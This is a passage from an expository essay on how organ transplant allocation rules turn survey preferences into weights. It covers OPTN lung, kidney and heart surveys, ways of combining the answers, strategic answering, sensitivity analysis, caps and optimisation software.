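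The last of these is hard to attribute to superior medical knowledge, since Neuberger and colleagues cite similar survival rates. All three groups gave low priority to the patient with alcohol-related disease and to a prisoner, so a panel of doctors would have endorsed the public's answers on those two patients.

Clark and colleagues compared 908 kidney patients with 113 professionals, along with small groups of carers and donors. They did not survey the general public. Their method expresses each preference as the extra years of waiting that would balance it:

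| Advantage of one patient over another | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| One more dependant | 1.4 years | 1.6 years |
| Ten years younger | 1.6 years | 4.8 years |
| One percentage point better kidney survival from tissue matching | 1.4 years | 1.3 years |
| No disease that shortens life, rather than a moderate one | None | 4.5 years |
| A moderate disease that shortens life, rather than a severe one | 15.3 years | 19.4 years |

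Professionals and patients clearly differ on age and on moderate disease. Professionals would put a 20-year-old ahead of a 65-year-old who had waited about 21 years longer, while patients would do so for a difference of about seven years. The researchers also report a statistically significant difference on dependants, but it is tiny compared with the margin of error, and I would not base a correction on it.

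Professionals and patients may have answered differently because professionals know more about how age and high blood pressure affect survival. But patients, whose average age was 55, also had a personal reason to oppose a rule that favours the young, and such strategic answers are a problem when combining the groups' responses. The survey cannot separate these explanations because it did not show respondents the survival figures and then repeat the questions.

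Other studies suggest that the public cares more about equity and professionals more about getting the most from each organ. The review *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* describes an Australian study in which a large representative sample of the public favoured the sickest patients, those who had waited longest and those who were hardest to match. Health professionals favoured giving the best organs to the young or to patients likely to survive longest. According to a summary by Keswani and colleagues, *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* (Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues, 2016) found that ethicists, health professionals and the public preferred significantly different policies.

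But the pattern does not always hold. The same review cites German interviews in which patients and their representatives favoured people with a higher life expectancy. In Elalouf's study, 15 of the 25 experts chose a patient with a 70% chance of success who had waited four years over one with a 90% chance who had waited one year. The public slightly preferred the patient with the better chance, by 45% to 39%. The experts' choices also fit poorly with their stated principles, since 13 of them had named prognosis as the most important criterion. Experts seem to be prone to the same inconsistencies that surveys find in other people.

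### Telling a missing fact from a different value

When experts and respondents disagree, the cause may be a missing fact, a different value or a survey artefact, which is an answer caused by the question's design. The pilot by Clark and colleagues, which analysed 60 responses, included an example of each. The 45-year-old with an impossible life expectancy was an artefact, and the team redesigned the question. Whether a patient's employment should count was a matter of values. Some respondents objected that counting it was unfair to retired people and those too ill to work, so the team asked everyone whether it should count and dropped it when most said no.

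Pilot respondents ranked "self-inflicted" illness highly, but they did not know that, according to medical professionals, alcohol and drug misuse rarely caused kidney failure and patients likely to abuse their bodies would not get a transplant anyway. The researchers therefore left the attribute out, which saved space in a short questionnaire. They did not give respondents this information and ask again, and some might still have wanted responsibility to count in the rare cases where it applied.

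A fuller procedure would go as follows:

1. Ask both sides for their reasons. "He will ruin the new kidney" is a prediction that doctors can check against records. "Parents should come first" is not.
2. Test the question. Look for impossible patients, scales that people read backwards and extreme values, and try another wording. If the answers move when only the presentation has changed, fix the question and collect new answers.
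3. Have experts write down the missing fact in a sentence or two. Show it to a random half of a new sample and ask both halves the same questions.
4. If the informed half answers differently, calculate the weights from its answers. If it doesn't, treat the disagreement as one about values and leave the weights alone.

The comparison between the two halves is essential because people change their answers anyway. It also lets respondents decide what difference the experts' corrections to the information make. An expert should adjust a weight directly only when people have made clear that it stands for a fact, for instance by saying that age matters to them only as a guide to survival. The rule can then use a better survival estimate instead of age.

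Supplying facts to respondents has its own risks. They may defer to a statement because it comes from doctors, and Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the kind and source of feedback affected people's judgements about kidney patients. Clark and colleagues told respondents that 86% of kidneys with a poor tissue match were still working after one year, compared with 90% of those with a perfect match. They had figures for longer periods but left them out to avoid overloading people. A larger or smaller gap after ten years might have changed the weight respondents gave to tissue matching, and no medical fact determines which period to show. Experts who disagree with one another should therefore agree on the wording of the facts before anyone sees the results.

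### An example with heavy drinking

One 30-year-old patient in the Duke survey drinks little, has had skin cancer, and scores 0.236. Another, also 30, drank heavily before diagnosis, has no other illness, and scores 0.103. The model predicts that about 70% of respondents would choose the lighter drinker. Suppose a panel of kidney doctors thinks this is too harsh on the heavier drinker. The results in the rest of this example are invented.

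The panel first asks a few dozen people why they chose as they did. Some say the drinker destroyed his own kidneys, some say he will destroy the next one, and some say a person who drinks that much deserves less help. The first two reasons are factual claims, so the panel checks the records and writes: "This patient's drinking did not cause the kidney failure. The patient has stopped, and doctors expect a new kidney to last as long as it would in anyone else of the same age." The second sentence must be true of the patients the weight will apply to, so if former heavy drinkers lose new kidneys sooner, the panel has to say so.

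The researchers then recruit 400 new people and show the statement to half of them. Among those who do not see it, 69% choose the lighter drinker, compared with 52% of those who do. The gap is 17 percentage points, with a margin of error of about nine, so the statement probably affected people's choices. The odds in favour of the lighter drinker fall from 2.2 to 1.1, and the two patients receive almost equal scores.

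The researchers can't simply change one number, though, because drinking affects other comparisons. Of the 28 pairs in the Duke survey, 16 compare a heavy drinker with a light one, and the researchers need informed answers to all 16 before refitting the scores. The other 12 pairs provide a check because both patients drink the same amount, so a statement about drinking should hardly affect the choice. If those answers also change, people may be reacting to something else, such as a general feeling that the doctors want them to be lenient.

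The panel should test a statement about skin cancer separately. If respondents learned about both conditions at once, nobody could tell which fact had changed their minds.

Suppose 68% of the informed half had still chosen the lighter drinker. The doctors would have learned that most people hold heavy drinking against a patient even when it did not damage the patient's kidneys and poses no special risk to the new kidney. They might find that unfair, and might well be right, but in overriding it they would no longer be correcting a mistake about medicine.

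### When clinicians dislike an informed answer

Whether to favour patients with dependants is the clearest example of a question that medical expertise cannot fully answer. A doctor may know whether parents look after a transplanted kidney better than other people do. One participant interviewed by Keswani and colleagues doubted that they do, and records could settle the point. But records cannot show how much a child's need for a parent should count against another patient's extra years of waiting.

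Experts also disagree about how much dependants should count. When Elalouf asked the 25 experts to rate each criterion from 1 to 7, dependants averaged 3.6 with a standard deviation of 2.1, while prognosis averaged 5.9 with a standard deviation of 1.3. If medical training taught people how to weigh dependants, the experts' ratings would probably be closer together.

Elalouf describes interviews with nephrologists from 15 Australian centres, who had personal views about equity and benefit to society but thought policy-makers and the public should decide how to balance the two. Some nephrologists also had interests of their own, because they felt they had to protect their centre's reputation by selecting "good" patients.

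Another reason to let informed public values stand is that the organs come from the public. Oedingen and colleagues argue that people need to accept the allocation rules before they will agree to donate. Neuberger and colleagues cite a US study in which people who had chosen not to donate had little trust that allocation was fair. Neither point proves that following a survey would increase donation, but it would be hard to defend a rule to donors' families if doctors had changed it to match their own preferences without telling anyone.

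Informed people can still be prejudiced, however. The American Medical Association's criteria, as Neuberger and colleagues list them, rule out considering a patient's contribution to society or role in causing the illness, whatever the public thinks. Survey respondents also bear none of the consequences, whereas clinicians have to explain the result to the patient who is passed over. Doctors who find a weight indefensible may try to get around it by requesting exceptions or turning down organs. According to Elalouf, Johri and Ubel (2003) argued in *Setting organ allocation priorities* that policy should neither blindly follow transplant professionals, whose backgrounds differ from most people's, nor rest solely on the public's morals.

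The stronger case is for letting the informed answer stand unless it breaks a limit that applies to everyone, including doctors. Clinicians can argue for such a limit in public, as anyone else can, but their dislike of a result should not be enough to change it. The prisoner in the liver survey shows why the limit has to apply to both the public and doctors. The public, the family doctors and the gastroenterologists all gave him low priority, so moving the decision from one group to another would not have helped him, but a rule against considering criminal records would have.

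## Combining the answers of patients, clinicians and the public

Respondents who know the relevant facts will still disagree, but an allocation rule needs one set of weights. Somebody has to decide whose answers count and how to combine them. The OPTN has faced this problem organ by organ since 2018, when its board decided to use composite scores instead of rules that sort patients into fixed classes. Its committees surveyed patients, professionals and the public about lungs in 2020, kidneys in 2022 and hearts in 2024.

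### From comparisons to weights

The surveys use the analytic hierarchy process, a method from the 1970s that turns comparisons between pairs of attributes into weights. As OPTN (2024) explains in a presentation on hearts, respondents say which attribute in each pair is more important and how much more important it is. They rate the difference on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance). The Duke survey did not ask how much more important an attribute was.

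Suppose a respondent considers urgency three times as important as survival after the transplant and five times as important as closeness to the donor's hospital, and considers survival twice as important as closeness. Each row of this table compares one attribute with all three:

| | Urgency | Survival | Closeness | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
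| Survival | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Closeness | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, so the mean for urgency is ∛(1 × 3 × 5) = 2.47. Dividing each of the three means by their total, 3.80, gives the weights.

The answers are slightly inconsistent, as in the three-patient example from the Duke study. The first and third answers together imply that urgency counts six times as much as closeness, not five. The weights are a compromise, with ratios of 2.8, 5.3 and 1.9.

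The numbers on the scale are also more exact than the opinions they represent. Taherkhani, Sepehri and colleagues (2019), in *Identification and weighting of kidney allocation criteria*, point out that the method records "very strong importance" as a 7, although the respondent may only mean roughly 7. In the example, changing the 5 to a 7 would cut the weight on closeness from 12% to 10%.

### What an average hides

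The usual way to combine several people's ratings is to take the geometric mean again. An ordinary average would depend on which attribute the survey listed first. If one person rates urgency nine times as important as survival and another thinks the reverse, the average of 9 and 1/9 is 4.6 in favour of urgency. If the survey had listed survival first, the average would have been 4.6 in favour of survival. The geometric mean is 1 in either order, which means the two attributes count equally.

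But a combined score of 1 can mean that everyone finds the two attributes equally important, or that half the group strongly favours one and half the other. Suppose a second respondent has the same views as the first, but with urgency and survival swapped. Their combined weights are 0.43 for urgency, 0.43 for survival and 0.14 for closeness, which match neither respondent's views.

Combining the weights can change who gets the organ. For example, three patients might be at the same distance from the donor. The first has the highest possible rating for urgency and zero for survival, the second has the opposite ratings, and the third has 0.6 on both. The first respondent would choose the first patient, and the second respondent the second. Under the combined weights, the third patient ranks highest, with 0.52 points against 0.43 for each of the others. A committee should know that it is making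 this compromise, though it may be a fair one because the third patient is both respondents' second choice.

The lung survey contained a real disagreement of this kind. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that patients and hospital professionals both gave some extreme ratings in each direction when they compared urgency with one-year survival, but the averages leaned only moderately either way. A committee that saw only the averages might conclude that people had no strong views.

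Taherkhani and colleagues asked ten experts to rate criteria for kidney allocation in Iran. When choosing which criteria to include, they kept the lowest and highest ratings as well as the geometric mean, then combined the three numbers into one. A committee could just as well look at all three.

### Who answered, and how much each answer counted

The OPTN put each survey on its website and promoted it at meetings, so respondents selected themselves. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* (Larkin, 2022) and *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (Messick, 2024) describe the two later surveys.

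| | Lungs, 2020 | Kidneys, 2022 | Hearts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 196 | 431 | 702 |
| Transplant hospital professionals | 44% | 65% | 56% |
| Patients (for hearts, also caregivers) | 31% | 10% | 20% |
| Ranked highest | Being under 18 | Urgency | Urgency |
| Ranked lowest | Placement efficiency | Closeness | Closeness |
| Status of the new rule | In force since March 2023 | In development in January 2025 | In development in May 2026 |

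Most respondents counted as patients in the lung and kidney surveys had already received a transplant or were related to someone who had. People still waiting for one may answer differently, and those too ill to fill in a survey are especially easy to miss. A participant at one meeting about the lung survey complained that the OPTN was hearing from professionals and well-informed patients but not from the seriously ill, many of whom would not understand the attributes.

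Because hospital professionals answered in the greatest numbers, a simple average leans towards their views. The lung and kidney reports therefore also give results in which each of six groups counts equally. The choice of weighting can change the result considerably. Suppose 80 professionals favour urgency over survival by 3 to 1, and 20 patients favour survival by 3 to 1. Urgency wins by 1.9 to 1 if every person counts equally, but the result is a tie if each group does.

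Giving each group equal weight is not neutral either, because the weights depend on how the OPTN divides respondents into groups. Four of the six groups in the lung survey consisted of professionals: hospital staff, procurement staff, tissue-typing laboratory staff, and others in transplantation, medicine or research. Together these four groups had two-thirds of the total weight, but they would have had one-third if the OPTN had counted them as a single group.

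The published weights for hearts match a simple average across five groups, so 12 laboratory professionals had as much influence as 396 hospital professionals.

No statistical method can settle how much influence each group deserves. Patients' lives depend on the result, surgeons see many more cases than any patient does, and the public supplies the organs. A committee can at least calculate the weights with different shares of influence for each group and check whether the order of the attributes changes. If it does, the committee is choosing between groups and should explain its choice.

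### What the old lung rule implied

To judge the survey's results, the lung committee needed to know what weights its existing rule implied, since the rule stated none. The rule sorted patients into 36 classes, mainly by distance, age and blood type. Within each class, it ranked patients aged 12 or over by a lung allocation score from 0 to 100, which combined urgency and expected survival. Patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital always came before those further away.

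Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, worked backwards from the rankings. They took 6,466 match runs for adult donors from 2018, with about 400 patients on each, and looked for the weighted sum that best reproduced the order:

priority = 0.040 × lung allocation score − 0.007 × distance + 1.008 × blood type − 1.601 × child

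Distance is in nautical miles. Blood type is 1 if identical to the donor's and −1 if compatible but not identical. Child is 1 for patients under 12. The formula's rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the real ones.

In the formula, 25 more points on the lung allocation score count as much as being 143 miles closer to the donor, and each adds 1 point of priority. Stewart and colleagues compare a patient 200 miles away who scores 50 with a much sicker one 251 miles away who scores 90, both with the donor's blood type. The old rule offered the lungs to the closer patient because the sicker one was one mile outside the zone. The formula reverses the order, giving the sicker patient 2.85 points and the closer one 1.61.

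Closeness accounted for 81% of the total weight. Stewart and colleagues caution that their weights may not match what policy-makers intended. The old rule gave distance absolute priority between zones and none within a zone, and the formula blends the two. In a presentation on the new system, Farr (2022) read too much into the 81% figure by treating it as showing how the transplant community had thought when it negotiated the old policy.

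The 81% also comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 miles away, a distance that might rule out a transplant anyway. With a maximum of 1,000 miles, the same formula gives closeness about 48%, which is still more than any other attribute.

A committee can use a benchmark like this to see how big a change the survey's answers would bring and which patients would move up or down, but not to determine what the weights should be. Alcorn mentions that the OPTN could also adopt the formula as a fallback if the community could not agree on new priorities. This would keep roughly the old priorities without the hard boundaries.

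### How far the lung rule followed the survey

The table compares the weights from the match runs with the survey results and the rule that took effect in March 2023, all in percentages. The committee's published answers add up to only 91, so they are approximate.

| Attribute | Old rule | Committee's answers | Survey, groups counted equally | Rule from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7 | 27 | 18 | 25 |
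| Survival after transplant | 3 | 10 | 19 | 25 |
| Age | 4 | 26 | 22 | 20 |
| Hard to match | 5 | 10 | 18 | 15 |
| Prior living donor | None | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| Closeness | 81 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

For lungs from adult donors, the old rule gave age a weight of 4%, which worked against children under 12 because older patients came first. In both the survey and the new rule, being under 18 became an advantage.

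The rule gives urgency and survival equal weight, which is closer to the almost even split in the survey than to the committee's own answers, which favoured urgency by 27 to 10. The survey may not be the only reason, since its question was about surviving one year and the rule counts five. Several respondents had commented that one year was too short.

The even split also hid a difference between groups. When Alcorn compared only these two attributes, the general public gave survival 64% of the weight and urgency 36%, while hospital professionals gave urgency 56%. Urgency had 67% of the weight in the old lung allocation score, so every group wanted survival to count for more than it did in that score.

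The rule departed from the survey most clearly by giving prior living donors a weight of 5% instead of 11%. The people surveyed wanted children to have high priority, and Messick describes how the committee simulated different weights to find out what that required. A weight of 20% was likely to achieve the transplant rate the committee wanted for children, and a higher weight would have made little difference. The weight on closeness stayed at the survey's 10% until the OPTN raised it in 2026.

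### Kidneys and hearts

The kidney committee moved much further from its survey results. Larkin and White (2022) stress in *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* that the answers were "not being rigidly used to prescribe weights". The committee built one scenario from the survey and its own answers, then asked for simulations of more extreme ones. One raised the weight on transplant outcomes from 10% to 40%, and another raised the weight on closeness from 10% to 30%.

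Later, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched for weights that would meet goals such as reducing deaths on the waiting list and narrowing racial gaps in transplant rates. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) lists four resulting policies. All four give 40% of the weight to antibodies that rule out donors and 9.6% to medical urgency, defined here as having lost dialysis access or being about to lose it. A patient whose antibodies rule out the most donors would therefore outrank an otherwise identical urgent patient, whereas survey respondents had preferred the urgent patient.

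The committee had a good reason to depart from their answer. Its first simulations showed fewer transplants for the patients whose antibodies make them hardest to match. Suitable kidneys are so rare for these patients that they must rank near the top whenever one appears. The 40% also benefits fewer patients than it might seem to, because the rating scale reserves most of those points for patients whose antibodies rule out more than 99.9% of donors.

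In September 2023, the OPTN's board also told the committee to reduce the number of unused kidneys and out-of-sequence allocations. The committee had to rework its simulations to cover these goals, which the survey was not designed to address.

For hearts, the groups agreed far more closely:

| Attribute | Five groups combined | Patients and caregivers | Hospital professionals | General public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
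| Urgency | 37.4% | 37.5% | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Being a child | 23.7% | 22.4% | 24.9% | 24.5% |
| Prior living donor | 14.1% | 13.8% | 13.8% | 14.9% |
| Hard to match | 10.8% | 10.9% | 10.4% | 10.1% |
| Good outcome after transplant | 6.2% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| Long wait | 4.6% | 5.0% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Closeness | 3.2% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 3.0% |

The committee has yet to set final weights, but it has decided to leave outcomes after transplant out of the first version, mainly because it has no prediction model that the field would readily accept. Members had expected respondents to rank outcomes fairly high, and when the weight came out low, they took it as further support for leaving outcomes out. When closeness also received a low weight, they suggested that it might have to be higher to make placement efficient and asked the public to explain its reasoning. The committee may be right in both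 cases, but it learns little from its survey if it accepts the answers it agrees with and questions the others.

### Answers that serve the respondent

Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, doubt that people's answers show what they think is fair. Staff at a small rural hospital gain if organs travel further, while staff at a large urban one gain if organs stay close, so both have a reason to misstate their views. Hospitals may also favour whichever measure makes their results look better, one-year or five-year survival. Patients can exaggerate the importance of attributes they have.

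Anagnostides and colleagues cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting. It applies when people can rank three or more options in any order and a rule picks one winner from their rankings without using chance. If every option wins under some combination of rankings, then either one person is a dictator, whose top choice always wins, or someone can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

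In an allocation survey, the options are complete sets of weights, and people submit ratings instead of rankings. Gibbard's original version also covers this case and shows that, unless there is a dictator, no procedure can guarantee that everyone has an answer that is best whatever the others answer.

Averages are especially easy to manipulate. Suppose three people think closeness should get 5%, 10% and 15% of the weight. The average is 10%, but if the third person claims to want 30%, it rises to the 15% they really want. The median, or middle answer, would stay at 10%. If everyone wants the result to be as near as possible to their own ideal, nobody can gain by lying about a single weight when the committee uses the median. This does not contradict the theorem, which allows for any preferences at all. A full set of weights is harder to protect, because the medians may not add up to 100%,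 and rescaling them can bring back the incentive to lie.

The theorem shows that manipulation is possible, but not that it is common or has much effect. One person among 702 can change the result only slightly, though weighting groups equally gives members of small groups more influence. In the heart survey, each laboratory professional had a sixtieth of the total influence, compared with about a two-thousandth for each hospital professional. Patients' weights in that survey were very close to everyone else's, so there is little sign that patients as a group skewed their answers. The OPTN reported all hospital professionals together, so readers cannot tell whether rural and urban hospitals pulled the results in opposite directions. Publishing the answers by hospital size and location would be a simple way to check.

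### The weight for prior living donors

Anagnostides and colleagues single out the 13.9% weight that a survey on heart allocation gave to past organ donors. They argue that for a fixed pool of patients the weight should apparently be zero, because a past donation does not make anyone's heart disease more urgent. The figure appears to come from the OPTN's 2024 survey, which gives about 13.9% if every respondent counts equally and 14.1% if every group does.

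The heart committee had also found the weight surprisingly high. Its members reasoned that many patients and caregivers had answered and probably wanted to encourage donation. The results do not support this explanation, because patients and caregivers gave prior donors 13.8%, the same as hospital professionals did and less than the general public did.

Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge the main argument for a positive weight, that priority may encourage people to donate and so enlarge the pool of organs. A respondent to the lung survey gave the example of ten living donors adding their organs to 100 from deceased donors. If one of the ten later needs a transplant, 109 other people still receive one, compared with 100 if there had been no living donors.

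The calculation assumes that all ten donated because of the promised priority, but some would have donated anyway. It also treats different organs as interchangeable. Living donors mostly give kidneys, so if a former kidney donor moves ahead on the heart list, a heart patient waits longer because of a donation that helped a kidney patient. The case for priority is therefore stronger on the kidney list, where the patients who wait longer also benefit from living donation.

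Some respondents had reasons unrelated to incentives. In the kidney survey, a living donor wrote that they had been told they would go to the top of the list if they ever needed a transplant, and that anything less would be bad faith. Others objected that donating should not give someone priority, or that not everyone has the chance to donate. A committee that wants to encourage donation needs evidence about how many extra donors a given weight would attract, while one that wants to keep a promise needs to know what hospitals told donors. The committee cannot tell from the 14% alone which of these aims respondents had in mind.

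### How much to ask, and of how many people

The six attributes in the lung survey made 15 pairs, and the ten in the planned kidney score would make 45. The OPTN kept the lung survey shorter by grouping blood type, antibodies and height, because records can show how much each reduces a patient's chance of a match. Respondents still had to make 16 comparisons and took eight minutes on average, or about 30 seconds per comparison.

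Anagnostides and colleagues think it is too much to ask respondents for a complete set of comparisons. They also object to telling respondents to assume that all else is equal. A respondent to the kidney survey raised the same objection to comparing a child with an adult expected to keep a kidney for a long time, because the child would normally be expected to live longer. Anagnostides and colleagues would rather ask about goals, as Zilberstein and colleagues did.

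Even simple wording can distort survey answers. Four days after the kidney survey opened, the OPTN changed its description of "a very nearby candidate" to make clear that the other patient was a very long flight away. People who had already answered might have imagined a much shorter trip and so given closeness less weight.

A small panel would have more time to discuss such problems. Taherkhani and colleagues relied on ten experts and met each of them in person. Most already made decisions or policy on organ allocation in Iran. The experts gave medical emergency the highest weight, as did respondents to the much larger American kidney survey. But each member of a panel of ten has far more influence over the result, so the choice of members matters even more.

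The OPTN's Ethics Committee urged wide outreach for the lung survey, including to the general public, and the American Society of Transplant Surgeons expected broad participation to produce a more balanced proposal. Alcorn reported in a conference abstract that hundreds of participants had given the OPTN new insights into the community's priorities, and that the OPTN had adjusted its method after each survey. Surveying many groups also makes it easier to notice when one disagrees with the rest. In the lung survey, procurement professionals ranked prior living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. A panel made up mainly of procurement staff could have mistaken that view for a consensus.

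## Correcting and limiting the weights before use

A committee can survey the right people, combine their answers fairly and still get weights it does not want to use. The weights might violate discrimination law, or rank patients in an order that no clinician could explain to a patient who is passed over. Correcting the weights before the rule takes effect is easier than making exceptions patient by patient, but every correction replaces some of the respondents' judgement with someone else's.

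### Barring an attribute

The simplest correction is to leave an attribute out of the rule, no matter how many respondents want it to count. For example, a ban on considering criminal records is easy to announce and check, because anyone can read the rule and see that it gives no points for a clean record.

Barring an attribute from the weights works less well when another part of the system still lets it affect who gets an organ. No US rule gives points for wealth, but patients may register at several hospitals, which takes money for travel and repeated medical evaluations. Anagnostides and colleagues found that about 80% of the heart patients who registered at more than one hospital between 2010 and 2024 got a transplant, compared with 73% of the others. Money probably explains only part of the gap, since the patients with multiple registrations also tended to have a more urgent status.

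Barring a factor from the formula can also remove medical information. Telukunta and colleagues describe how the KDPI formula gave kidneys from Black donors worse scores whether or not the donor carried a risky form of APOL1, a gene linked to kidney failure. They say this added to the number of unused kidneys. Dropping race from the formula removes the unfairness, but also any information race provided about the risky form. Testing donors for that form would probably be better than either keeping race or dropping it.

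The committee also has to decide how to reassign the weight of an attribute it bars. The weights worked out earlier from one respondent's comparisons were 0.65 for urgency, 0.23 for survival and 0.12 for closeness. If the committee bars closeness and scales up the other two in proportion, urgency's weight rises from 0.65 to 0.74, even though no one asked for urgency to count for more.

### Testing how much one weight matters

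Before changing a weight, a committee should find out how far it can move before the ranking changes. Suppose two patients are waiting for the same organ:

| | Weight | Patient P | Patient Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.65 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Survival | 0.23 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Closeness | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Total score | | 0.678 | 0.634 |

P is more urgent, and Q is better on everything else. P leads by 0.044.

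Now let the urgency weight be u, and let survival and closeness share the rest in the same proportion as before, 23 to 12. P is 0.3 ahead on urgency, 0.5 behind on survival and 0.3 behind on closeness. On the last two together, P's average deficit is (0.23 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.3) / 0.35 = 0.431. So

P's lead = 0.3u − 0.431(1 − u)

The lead disappears at u = 0.431 / 0.731, or about 0.59, and below that Q gets the organ. The threshold depends only slightly on where the lost weight goes. It is 0.595 if all of it goes to survival and 0.577 if all of it goes to closeness.

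The committee can compare 0.59 with the uncertainty in the survey, for example by drawing many random samples from the respondents, with repeats allowed, and calculating the weights for each sample. If the urgency weight nearly always falls between 0.62 and 0.68, the survey supports putting P first. If it ranges from 0.55 to 0.75, a slightly different set of respondents could have put Q first. The committee should also check each group separately, because an average of 0.65 could combine 0.70 for patients with 0.56 for professionals.

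In this example, P's lead depends largely on one answer. The respondent called urgency three times as important as survival, but few people could say with confidence whether they meant two times or three. If the answer had been two, the weights would have been 0.595, 0.276 and 0.128, and P's lead would have shrunk from 0.044 to 0.002.

Errors in the medical predictions can also change the result. If P's urgency rating were 0.83 instead of 0.9, Q would rank above P under the original weights. A committee might do more good by improving the estimate of who is about to die than by spending months debating whether urgency should get a weight of 60% or 65%.

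The committee can also use the threshold when consulting clinicians. It can describe P and Q to them without showing the scores and ask who should go first. If most choose Q, their choice implies an urgency weight below 0.59, and the committee can show them which other patients would lose priority under such a weight. The committee should not adjust the weight just to get the clinicians' preferred order for this pair, because the same weight is used to rank everyone else.

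### Limits and caps

Experts can set a range for a weight and use the survey to set its value within that range. The Duke method is a strict version, since it uses survey scores only to break ties. A looser version sets a minimum and a maximum for each weight. If the experts cap urgency at 50% and scale up the other weights, the example weights become 50%, 33% and 17%, and Q beats P by 0.65 to 0.58.

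Capping a single weight makes the most sense when the committee has a specific reason to distrust one answer, for instance because a small group with something to gain pushed it up. The lung committee did something similar when it gave prior living donors 5% instead of the survey's 11%. A cap is also easier to explain than a new set of weights, because the committee has to defend only one number.

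But experts who set a ceiling of 50% rather than 60% are making a value judgement of their own. They can also make the range so narrow that the survey hardly matters. If they allow urgency only between 60% and 70%, and the other two weights stay in the same ratio to each other, P beats Q whatever the respondents say. To guard against this, the experts could fix the limits and publish their reasons before they see the survey results.

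Capping an attribute's weight does not limit how often that attribute determines who gets an organ. When two patients are equally urgent and expected to live equally long, closeness determines which of them gets it, even if its weight is only 12%. If the committee wants prior donation to change the outcome for at most one organ in a hundred, it has to count how often that happens on realistic patient lists.

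### From one pair to the whole list

A list of 400 patients contains nearly 80,000 pairs, each with its own threshold. The order of a pair can also change from donor to donor, because the patients' closeness to the donor changes. By testing P and Q, the committee learns that their threshold is 0.59, but not how many patients a year would be affected by moving the weight there.

To find out, analysts feed records of past donors and patients into a simulation and run it with several values of the weight, say 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. For each value they count the deaths on the waiting list, the transplants and the years patients survive afterwards. They also need to count these separately by age, blood type and distance from the hospital, because a change that looks harmless on average may do harm almost entirely to one group, as the Duke tie-breaker did to pairs with difficult blood types.

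Simulating several years shows effects that comparing today's scores cannot, because each transplant changes who is still waiting. If patient Q gets today's organ, patient P may die before the next one arrives, or may become urgent enough to rank first.

A simulation's accuracy depends on its assumptions about how people will behave. In 2018, a new US heart rule gave higher priority to patients on a balloon pump, a device that supports a failing heart. Anagnostides and colleagues report that the share of patients whose doctors used the pump to support them until a transplant then rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. Some of those patients may have needed it, but a simulation based on records from before the change would have kept the share near 7% and underestimated how many patients would be near the top of the list. Analysts should therefore rerun the simulation with doctors responding to the new incentives,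 even if they can only guess how strongly.

### Asking for goals and letting software find the rule

In the examples so far, the committee picks the weights and the simulation shows the results. People can also choose the results they want and use software to search for a rule that produces them, as in the heart study by Zilberstein and colleagues. Dickerson and Sandholm (2015) built a system of this kind, *FutureMatch*, for kidney exchange after helping to run the computing side of a large national exchange.

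Experts first choose a goal, such as maximizing the total time that transplanted kidneys last. The software then uses records of all US living-donor kidney transplants since 1987 to estimate how good each possible match would be. It also learns a "potential" for each kind of patient-donor pair, which measures how useful the pair would be if it stayed in the pool. A pair with a type O donor, for instance, has a high potential because people of any blood type can accept the donor's kidney.

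Suppose, using invented numbers, that two matches would each produce one good transplant today, but one uses a type O donor with a potential of 0.3 and the other a type A donor with a potential of 0.1. After subtracting the potentials, the matches are worth 0.7 and 0.9, so the software uses the type A donor and saves the type O donor for someone harder to match. Exchanges normally consider only the current pool and would treat the two matches as equal. Dickerson and Sandholm say that in their experience people are poor at working out these adjustments.

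In tests on data from a real exchange, FutureMatch did better on the chosen goal than ordinary matching. Even when its goal enforced equity, it was more efficient than ordinary matching that aimed only at efficiency. Enforcing equity presumably still made it less efficient than planning ahead for efficiency alone would have, but planning ahead more than offset the loss. *Penalties and Rewards for Fair Learning in Paired Kidney Exchange Programs* (Carvalho, Caulfield and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from a full-scale simulation of Canada's programme, in which weights that software had learned for a fairness goal also increased the number of transplants.

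Researchers have since turned to organs from deceased donors. *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (2025) describes work by Papalexopoulos and colleagues on the US lung score, which balanced placement efficiency, fairness and survival. The score suits this approach because it is a weighted sum with only a few weights, so the search is manageable and people can still read the result. *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026) applies potentials to heart transplants.

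The main argument for asking about goals is that few people can foresee what a weight will do. A respondent who wants fewer deaths on the waiting list has to guess whether a weight of 60% or 70% on urgency would achieve that, while software can try both. Asking about goals also makes some corrections unnecessary. If a weight has an unexpected effect on people with type O blood, the software can allow for it without anyone needing to notice it.

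But goals conflict, so someone still has to decide how many extra years of life after transplants would justify one more death on the waiting list. That number is also a weight, although people may find it easier to think about than a weight on closeness. People also care about how a system gets its results. A respondent might want the most years of life from the available organs and still object to a rule that does this by never giving a kidney to anyone over 70. A list of goals would not stop the software from finding such a rule, so the committee still needs bars and limits.

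Clinicians may also distrust a rule they can't understand. Anagnostides and colleagues respond that kidney exchanges replaced simple rules with matching software whose details clinicians cannot understand, and that the field accepted it after extensive testing. This is a fair point about matching, where everyone agrees that more transplants are better, but it is less convincing when people disagree about who should get them.

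### Keeping disagreement in the rule

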